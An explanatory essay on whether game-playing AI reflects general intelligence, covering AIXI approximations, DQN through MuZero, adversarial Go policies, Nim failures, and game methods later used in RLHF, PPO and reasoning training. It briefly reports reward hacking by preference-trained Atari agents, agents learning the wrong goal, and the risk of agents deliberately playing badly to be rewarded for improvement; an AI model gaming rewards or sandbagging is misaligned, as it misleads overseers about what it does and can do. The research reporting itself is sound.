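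The memoryless controller also did about as well as the AIXI approximation had with a similar amount of experience. After roughly 50,000 moves, the controller averaged −0.2 points per move, while the approximation had averaged between −1 and 1, depending on its settings. After about 250,000 moves, the approximation averaged 1 to 1.5. Each move subtracts a point, so an agent would average 1.5 by eating one piece of food every four moves and avoiding all other penalties.

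The comparison is rough because Hamilton and colleagues trained their controller to maximise its reward per game, not per move, and did not report what it could do with 250,000 moves. An agent can evidently do fairly well in this game without memory, though the comparison does not show that memory is useless. Food was plentiful and the agent could sense it nearby, so the current observation was usually enough to choose a good move.

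When Hamilton and colleagues removed the agent's ability to sense food and left only seven pieces, in fixed places, one of their agents with a model performed best. Another version of the same method did no better than the memoryless controller.

A game can therefore have a huge number of possible states without being a demanding test. The 4 × 4 grid is better evidence that the AIXI approximation could use its memory. Every square looks the same, so a controller without memory can't base its move on where it is. The approximation learned to play the grid almost perfectly.

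### Dependence on the programming language

One problem with universal intelligence is that its scores depend on the programming language used to measure the length of each game's shortest program. If a language had a one-bit command for Pac-Man but needed 12 and 13 bits for the one-button and two-button environments, the weights in the toy example would become 1/2, 1/4,096 and 1/8,192. The specialist would then score about 0.50 and the generalist about 0.05, reversing their ranking.

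The choice of programming language has only a limited effect on measured complexity. A program written in one language can run in another with the help of a translator, so switching languages changes K by at most the translator's length, whatever the program describes. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would only slightly affect the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

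Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of language can put AIXI's score as close as one likes to the lowest possible. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language puts its score as close as one likes to the highest possible.

One of their constructions is a "dogmatic" language. In this language, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. An AIXI that uses this language will follow the policy as long as it expects at least a small reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that it wouldn't actually lose all future reward. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does so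 too, and scores worse than random guessing.

Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, and their proof does not show that ordinary languages would produce absurd rankings. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt looked for the languages that are easiest to simulate in other languages, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only languages with a short translator to some standard language, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The formula's ranking of agents therefore depends on the choice of language, and Legg and Hutter's original claim that it involved no subjective criteria was too strong.

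### Environments that matter to nobody

Most of the environments in the sum are unrelated to anything people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth can do better there than AIXI. For example, it says nobody would want AIXI to drive a car, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

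Legg and Hutter were not sure that a human would score higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. This is a serious problem for using their scale to define AGI. If AGI means abilities about as broad as a human's, a high score would have to guarantee competence at the kinds of things humans do. But a single complicated environment, such as a hospital, has so little weight that an agent could fail there with almost no effect on its score.

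The reply is that an agent must learn quickly in a great many environments to get a very high score, and such an agent could probably learn to drive as well. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are computable, so the real world is close to one of the environments in the set. This is a reasonable defence of the scale as a measure of the ability to learn, but a passenger could still be in danger while the agent is learning to drive.

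One could also keep the wide range of environments but weight them differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, however, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method outperforms any other on average over all possible problems if every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight. Their weights still need a justification, and someone mainly interested in human work could choose weights that reflect how much each task matters to people.

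Critics have also objected that a gigantic table of stored answers could get a high score without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that it could, and say they do not care how an agent achieves its results. A table that worked across a huge range of environments would be very different from the stored moves that won *Ms. Pac-Man*, which worked in only one.

### Sampling games instead of counting every environment

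No one can apply the definition directly, because no computer can calculate K or test an agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test based on the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

In the same year, *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed restricting the environments to games that always end and have a limited score. A tester would write games in a *game description language*, a notation in which a short text specifies a complete game, and draw them at random. Games with shorter descriptions would be drawn more often, and this replaces the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. The agent's result would be its average score on the games drawn, an estimate that becomes more accurate as the tester draws more games.

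For the complexity of a game, Schaul and colleagues replaced K with

length of the description + log(time needed to run the game)

A computer can calculate this measure, unlike K. With base-2 logarithms, a game with a 100-bit description that takes 1,024 units of time has a complexity of 110.

Each agent would also have a limited amount of time to divide between learning and being tested. Points scored while learning would not count, so the agent could experiment freely. It would have to decide when to start the test, and could not return to learning afterward. Schaul and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because rewarding improvement would encourage agents to play badly on purpose at first.

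One language for describing games can define games similar to Pac-Man by specifying how many things of each colour there are, how they move and what happens when two collide. In some of these games, touching ghosts would earn points, so a bot with fixed rules for avoiding them would do badly. To do well across many such games, an agent would have to discover the rules by playing.

Schaul and colleagues argue that randomly generated games could rank agents even if most of the games were pointless. Every agent would fail at the impossible games and every reasonable agent would master the trivial ones, so the remaining games would decide the ranking. They also defend giving simple games more weight. Complex games far outnumber simple ones, so they still matter collectively, and a general agent should be able to manage the simple ones anyway. They compare an agent that fails at simple games to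 a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes.

The choice of language remains a problem. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages to describe in the language of Stanford University's General Game Playing Competition but only six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games, so it would come up much more often in a test that used Ludi. Schaul and colleagues suggested running several competitions with different languages, which would at least show whether an agent's rank depended on the language. They also conceded that if a language can describe only a narrow range of games, the test will mainly measure the skills those games require.

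## One learning method across Atari, chess and Go

The AIXI approximation learned nine games with the same code, but it started each one from scratch, so nothing it learned about tic-tac-toe could help it play poker. Its *training method* was general because one procedure produced competent players of several games. A *trained agent* is general if it can play many games, or at least altered versions of the game it learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction.

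Most of DeepMind's famous results on games are about training methods.

### From 49 Atari games to all 57

DeepMind's 2015 Atari learner, which did so poorly at Ms. Pac-Man, is a *deep Q-network* (DQN). It works as follows:

1. It shrinks the last four screens to small grey images and feeds them into a neural network.
2. For each joystick action, the network produces an estimate of the total reward to come.
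3. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one.
4. It stores what happened, and keeps going back over random samples of these memories to correct its estimates.

To correct an estimate, it moves the estimate toward

reward received + 0.99 × highest estimate in the next situation

Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 4. The move earns 1 point, and the highest estimate for the next move is 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the network raises its estimate for moving left.

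DeepMind tried the DQN on 49 games, with the same network design and the same settings for all of them. But it trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played Breakout had never seen Pong. To compare games with very different scores, researchers calculate

(agent's score − score of random play) ÷ (human score − score of random play)

The normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human player. The DQN reached at least 0.75 on 29 of the 49 games. On Ms. Pac-Man, random play scored 307 points, the human player 15,693 and the DQN 2,311, so the DQN's normalized score was (2,311 − 307) ÷ (15,693 − 307), or 0.13.

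It failed completely at Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. Random moves almost never get that far, so the program had no reward to learn from. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) dealt with such games by giving itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It also learned a range of more and less exploratory strategies, and learned during training which to use. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but it too needed a new network for each game.

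### AlphaZero, MuZero and Gato

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Experts had expected this to take at least another ten years, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

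AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine, and the estimates to judge the positions they lead to. The network then learns to predict which moves the search selected and who won the game. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

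AlphaZero needs the game's rules to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to predict what will follow from a move, as the AIXI approximation did. This allowed one method to master chess, shogi, Go and the Atari games.

Gato (2022) came closer to being a general agent. A single network with one set of weights could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 control tasks, mostly by having it imitate recordings of specialist agents. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of them. Gato could do many kinds of task, but other systems had already done most of the trial and error, one task at a time.

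| System | The same for every game | Learned again for each game |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Network design, learning procedure, settings | The whole network |
| Agent57 (2020) | Learning procedure, including the search for new situations | The whole network |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Search and self-play training; people supply the rules | The whole network |
| MuZero (2019) | Search and training, including how to learn a model of the game | The whole network, including that model |
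| Gato (2022) | One trained network | Nothing, for the tasks it was trained on |

These results are strong evidence that the methods are general, because a procedure that works only for one game would have failed at most of the others. They are much weaker evidence that any one trained network is general, since MuZero's chess network can no more play Pac-Man than Deep Blue could.

### How much practice the programs needed

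The DQN practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play, while the professional tester who set the human score practised for about two hours. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames per second, to pass the human baseline on the game that took it longest. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

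Human testers already know that ladders are for climbing and skulls signal danger, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the programs. But that knowledge is part of what makes people general, so if an agent has to relearn it for every game, the comparison should include that extra training.

Later methods needed much less practice. In 2022 DeepMind's MEME passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, practiced each game for only two hours, as the human tester did, and its median score across 26 games was 109% of the human score. Those games did not include Montezuma's Revenge, and EfficientZero still learned each one separately. But the old objection that such programs always need thousands of times more practice than a person is no longer true.

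### Small changes to a mastered Atari game

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that a network trained on the ordinary game scored at most 3 points after researchers made visual changes that would hardly trouble a person. Networks trained on an altered version from the start regularly scored over 300, so the changes had not made the game too hard. In one case, where the researchers had added a plain rectangle to the screen, training the old network further worked worse than training a new one from scratch.

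Many Atari cartridges include variations of the game. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that training on the default game sometimes helped with these variations, but helped less when a variation changed several things at once.

Such tests are hard to interpret because a change may simply make the game harder, so Blüml and colleagues looked mainly for changes that make it easier or leave the difficulty alone. They built on a 2024 discovery about Pong, a simple form of table tennis in which the computer opponent always moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball. Agents had learned to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and they played badly when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. A common method for showing which parts of the screen affect an agent's choice had highlighted the ball and both paddles,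 so the agents had appeared to be playing sensibly.

Blüml and colleagues made more than 200 variations of Atari games by editing the games' memory while they ran. They took agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames and tested them on some of the variations without further training. For comparison, 128 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes.

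The table gives average scores before and after the change. IMPALA is a learning method that runs many copies of a game at once, and here it also had a more complex network than the DQN.

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road stop moving | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
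| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a road, and the DQN could no longer do this when there was no traffic. Across the 15 games in the human study, people improved on 13, while IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10.

Ms. Pac-Man was one of the two games where people got worse. Measured above random play, their scores fell by about 37% in the new maze, while the DQN's fell by about 90%. But the DQN had started from a much higher score, and it still did almost as well as the people in the new maze. It had learned a lot about the original maze from its long training, but played at close to a beginner's level in a different one.

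The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The participants all played the changed version last, so part of their improvement may have come from practice. They also read a description of the game, which the agents did not have. The example that Blüml and colleagues reproduce explains the aim of Freeway and mentions that all the cars have stopped.

Written instructions matter most in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs toward her joey and can punch monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys and falling coconuts raised people's average score from 460 to 2,431 but lowered the DQN's from 9,669 to 19. The agents had learned to fight monkeys, which earned them plenty of points, but hadn't learned to rescue the joey, which nobody had told them about.

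An agent can also play well with a poor model of the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes a test of agents that learn to predict what will happen on the screen. The researchers froze each agent's finished model, trained a new player in it, and then tested that player in the real Pong. The new players did worse than the original agents, and the models often simulated the ball incorrectly. Each agent was trained only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result fits the finding that a Pong player can manage without paying much attention to the ball.

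### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network for the output in any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

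The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. The adversary otherwise plays badly, and amateurs beat it easily. The trick also works against other leading Go programs, and people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, carried out such attacks by hand.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a different kind of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new adversaries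 against each defended program, which examined 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used new versions of the ring trick. The defences did stop KataGo from losing to the original adversary, and after the nine rounds it was harder to beat when it had time to search. A new adversary won 81% of games against this version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Unlike the programs, a human player who understands the trick can deal with the new versions about as easily as the old one.

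### A simple game that self-play does not master

The Go results show that a program can win almost every ordinary game and still misjudge certain positions. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. A champion can steer the game toward positions it knows well.

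They studied this difference with Nim, in which players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The simple rule for perfect play starts with writing each heap's size in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, some move makes every count even, and that move wins.

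| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns contain an odd number of ones. Taking the whole heap of nine leaves 0, 2, 2 and 4 ones in the columns, so it is the winning move.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. In the opening position with five heaps, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last heap, when the only winning move is to take seven. It correctly rated the resulting position as unfavourable. It still did not find the right move in more than four million simulated games, because the network had given that move such a low probability that the search hardly tried it.

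The network correctly classified which player was winning in about 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six. With seven heaps its accuracy was little better than chance, although its results against earlier versions of itself kept improving for a while.

Two control experiments help explain the failure. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the neural network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. On five heaps, the table picked the best move about twice as often as the network did, so self-play could produce useful examples of ordinary Nim. In the other, they kept the network but let each player take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training, so it could learn a game with the same heaps. The network struggled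 with *parity*, whether a number is odd or even, which can change when a player takes a single counter.

These networks were small, and Zhou and Riis do not rule out a version of AlphaZero that could master Nim. But the seven-heap board has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess, so a game's size is a poor guide to how hard it is for a particular learning method.

### Memorised reactions or uniform training

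Critics can say that all these agents learned a huge collection of reactions to familiar situations, with little understanding of the game. Defenders of the methods can reply that the training was too uniform. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle works as well as following the ball, so an agent has no reason to prefer the ball. On this view, an agent trained on enough different versions of Pong would learn to watch the ball.

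The readings predict different results when an agent trains on many versions of a game and then meets a new one. If the agent only stores reactions, varied training will give it more of them but won't help much with the new version. If the problem was uniform training, the agent should cope with it. Risi and Preuss (2020), in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, report that training on many computer-generated levels made agents significantly more general. The language model that learned Pac-Man on many small mazes also cleared most of the unfamiliar mazes of similar difficulty, though it failed on a larger one. These results favour the defender, at least for modest changes. However, Blüml and colleagues caution that agents trained on varied levels can still learn the wrong goal.

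What the agent sees also matters. Blüml and colleagues tested some Pong agents that used the same kind of learning but saw only the objects on the screen. When the opponent stood still, these agents' average score fell from 18 to 12, while that of agents that saw the full picture fell from 18 to −15. Both groups had trained against equally predictable opponents, so uniform training cannot fully explain the larger drop.

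The Go experiments are harder to interpret. KataGo trained against more variety over nine rounds of new attacks, but it still lost to the next version of the same trick, as the critic would expect. However, each adversary had developed from the one before, so the attacks may have been too similar. The vision transformer result shows that the weakness isn't limited to KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent who builds such rings. They suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so nobody knows yet whether enough variety would fix the problem.

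Nim doesn't fit either interpretation well. The table only memorised, yet it chose better moves than the network after the same kind of training. The network had neither memorised the right moves nor learned the rule that produces them, although a person can learn that rule from a short explanation.

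## Whether methods developed on games helped elsewhere

None of the networks that mastered Go or the Atari games became a general AI system, but some of the methods behind them became parts of later systems. That is the best reason to count narrow game players as progress. Joanna Bryson makes a similar point in Scientific American, where she says that game playing and other narrow aims later advanced the field. The strength of this argument depends on what later builders reused and what they had to add.

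### Learning from human preferences

A game keeps its own score. Scrambling an egg does not produce a score, and a designer who invents one may leave out something that matters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply the reward by comparing examples. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
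2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. Its output is the predicted reward in step 1.

The reward model gives each clip a total, and the chance that a person prefers clip A is

e^(total for A) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

With totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the person picks B, training lowers A's total and raises B's. Chess ratings use the same idea to turn a difference in points into a chance of winning.

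Christiano and colleagues trained agents without access to the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the Atari agents learned a good deal on most games but could not beat the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula.

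The games also exposed a weakness in learning from feedback. In one test, a program that knew the true score replaced the human judges and gave all its feedback at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on and on. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports more "reward hacking", where an agent collects predicted reward without doing what people wanted.

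Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. People chose the best of four continuations of a text. When the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its descriptive writing to the original model's 86% of the time. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace its method to earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on human preferences then became a standard step in building chatbots.

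The comparisons, the reward model and the loop that connects them all carried over from the 2017 experiments. The main new ingredient was the starting point, a model that could already write. Ziegler and colleagues also had to stop it from drifting into nonsense that the reward model happened to like, so they used

predicted reward − β × log(probability of the text now ÷ its probability under the original model)

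where β sets the strength of the penalty. They took this penalty from earlier work on generating music and dialogue, not from games.

Preference learning also predates its use on Atari games. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of researchers who had tried it on much smaller problems, and their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks. Games were convenient for this because an agent can easily play for thousands of hours, and the game's score, which is hidden from the agent, measures how well it has learned what people want.

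### The update rule that came with it

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) with tests on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues later used PPO to adjust GPT-2, and OpenAI used it again for InstructGPT.

PPO deals with a common problem in reinforcement learning, which is that a large change after a few lucky results can ruin a good agent. It looks at the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and at the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. The training then maximises the smaller of two numbers:

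- ratio × advantage
- ratio, held between 0.8 and 1.2, × advantage

Suppose an action has a probability of 0.50 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.55 makes the ratio 1.1 and the result 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. Raising it to 0.75 makes the ratio 1.5, but the clipped result stops at 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The agent therefore gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.60 in one update.

On seven robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average score was 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. On Atari, PPO learned faster than two rival algorithms on 30 of the 49 games, but by the end of training one of the rivals was ahead on 28 games and PPO on 19.

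PPO needed little change to work on language, since choosing the next piece of text can be treated as an action. It is a clear example of a reusable component, but work on simulated robots contributed as much to it as work on games. PPO simplified a 2015 algorithm that its inventors had tested on simulated walking and hopping, so something like it might well have appeared without Atari.

### From Go to proofs and algorithms

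AlphaZero's method needs a set of legal moves and a reliable way to tell who has won. Mathematics can supply both if people write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system inspired by AlphaZero that learns to prove statements in Lean. AlphaProof and another system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

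DeepMind had already adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but seven are enough. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* explains that finding such a shortcut amounts to splitting a three-dimensional table into as few simple pieces as possible. There are so many ways to try that nobody knew the best method even for 3 × 3 matrices. AlphaTensor searched for shortcuts by playing a single-player game in which each move chose one piece.

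Both systems kept a network that suggests moves, a search that examines them, and training on the results. Self-play in the strict sense did not carry over, because a proof has no opponent that improves along with the program, so the builders had to find another source of problems at the right difficulty. AlphaProof also needed a language model, because a proof has endlessly many possible next steps, while a Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone.

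DeepMind's leaders claim that more systems descend from its game-playing agents, but some of the links are looser. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. He says the version of the Gemini language model that later won a gold medal at the Olympiad used an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". He draws only an analogy between AlphaEvolve's search for better computer code and the search for a good move. He also says the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he does not name the techniques.

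In August 2026 DeepMind published another retrospective, *From Atari to EVE Online*. In it, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) call games "the engine of AI research" and trace a path from Atari through Go to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and led to a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold is a weak example, because it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out and used neither self-play nor AlphaGo's tree search. The Go project more likely contributed experience, staff and confidence. DeepMind has an interest in telling the story this way, because the same post promotes its partnerships with game studios. But Moufarek and Bolton concede that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books", and they say only that skills from their newer game agents "may one day transfer" to real problems.

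### Training on answers that a computer can check

Since late 2024, developers have trained language models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check. The best-documented early example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning and an answer, and a simple rule rewards the correct attempts. If one of four attempts is correct and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely, because its reward is above the average, and the other three less likely, because theirs are below it. DeepSeek's algorithm is a variant of PPO.

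DeepSeek's R1, like the Atari agents, learned by trial and error from an automatic score, but it started from a pretrained model and reasoned in writing. Duffy's *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It’s Learning by Playing Games Again* describes R1's maths and coding problems as games that it "plays against itself", but R1 was answering questions, with no opponent.

The influence of games is harder to establish here than for preference learning. Ziegler and colleagues list researchers who were already using reinforcement learning to improve translations in 2015, with an automatic quality measure as the reward. Work on games helped show that the approach could work with large neural networks, but the idea of rewarding a checkable answer did not depend on games.

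### From Snake to mathematics

In these cases, people applied methods developed on games to other work. A more direct test is whether a model that practises a game gets better at something else. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model that accepts text and images.

Their main game was a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board. The model saw 36,000 positions and had to name the best move and the moves that would kill its snake. It got 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format. Xie and colleagues also made a puzzle called Rotation, where the model had to decide whether an object had turned by 90° or 180°. The training contained no mathematics problems. Afterwards they tested the model on three kinds of questions with images:

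| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Scenes of 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 |
| Snake and Rotation | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Mathematics problems (MM-Eureka, another team's model) | 50.1 | 28.4 | 79.3 |

The numbers are percentages of correct answers. Snake raised the average of the three columns from 49.1 to 62.3, but most of that gain came from counting and arithmetic questions about 3D scenes. The gain on the general mathematics tests was only 1.7 points.

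In one control, Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones, and the average was 49.4, almost the same as with no training. Improvement therefore required learning something about Snake, not just practice at producing long answers. In another control, training the model to copy the correct moves, without reinforcement learning, lowered the average to 47.2.

However, the game's prompts contained a good deal of mathematics. They gave the position of every snake and apple as coordinates and included instructions to find the nearest apple by calculating "Manhattan distances", the number of steps across plus the number of steps up or down. Without the advice on how to reason, the mathematics score was 48.0, just 0.3 above the original model's, though geometry still improved by more than 5 points. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and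 Rotation with angles and lengths, which suggests that the model learned specific skills shared by the games and the tests.

The comparison with MM-Eureka is also weaker than it looks. MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, while the original model scored 45.6%. Mathematics training seems unlikely to have made the model that much worse at geometry, and MM-Eureka may instead have answered in a form that the test did not accept.

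Xie and colleagues also report a result that limits the claim. When each model had enough attempts at a problem and needed only one to be correct, the original model did better than the one trained on games. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes, and may have narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all.

After the model was trained on Snake and Rotation, its average score rose from 670 to 1,370 at Ms. Pac-Man, fell from 9 to 0 at Breakout, and did not change at Pong.

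Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. In the closest study, *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a different small model on 100 games displayed as grids of text symbols and tested it on 3,100 reasoning puzzles. The model solved 63.5% of the puzzles, up from 56.0% before training. It solved 62.3% when trained on mathematics instead, and 59.0% when trained on code. The lead over mathematics training is small but probably not due to chance in the choice of puzzles (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0 points). However, some of the puzzles were games, and the results on mathematics competitions and real software problems were inconclusive.

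Training on several games seems to help more than training on one. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that it gave better results on six of nine tests, including a difficult mathematics competition. Merely showing a model a solved game in its prompt is less useful. In *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), doing so lowered accuracy on questions about real images by 1.3 points on average.

These studies make it likely that training on games can improve a language model's reasoning on other tasks, at least in small models. They do not show that games are especially good for this. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is still "actively debated" how far reinforcement learning on one subject, even mathematics, helps with others.

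### Text prediction and hindsight

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that games contributed little to the breadth of today's AI. Qwen could read the rules of Snake and answer geometry questions before anyone trained it on a game. Those abilities came from predicting text and learning from images. The network design behind modern language models came from research on translation.

The computing budget for InstructGPT supports the sceptic. Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second). GPT-3's text prediction had taken 3,640, about sixty times as much. But this small final step made a model more useful to people than one over a hundred times its size, so the amount of computing does not show how much a step matters. Developers have also used far more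 computing for reinforcement learning since then. A fair reading is that text prediction supplied most of the models' breadth, while methods earlier tested on games made that breadth easier to use and later improved the models' reasoning.

The sceptic also objects that anyone who traces a successful system back to earlier methods will find some that contributed, but will not notice the game-playing methods that led nowhere. Even the inventors of the successful methods did not foresee where they would lead. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues hoped to apply reinforcement learning to "complex real-world tasks", but their conclusion does not mention language models. Bryson's point is sound as a description of the past, but it gives little help in predicting which narrow work will matter next.

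### What a forecaster could have inferred in 2015

By the end of 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a forecaster could have read about DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play 49 Atari games with one design. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) had also introduced PPO's predecessor and used it to train simulated robots to walk and hop, without the built-in rules about balance and stepping that earlier methods usually needed.

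This made it reasonable to expect that similar methods would work on other problems where a program can practice easily and be scored automatically. People could predict this without any view about AGI, and it came true for formal proofs and computer code. They had no good reason to expect that such methods would turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, because text predictors were still too weak for the idea to be plausible.

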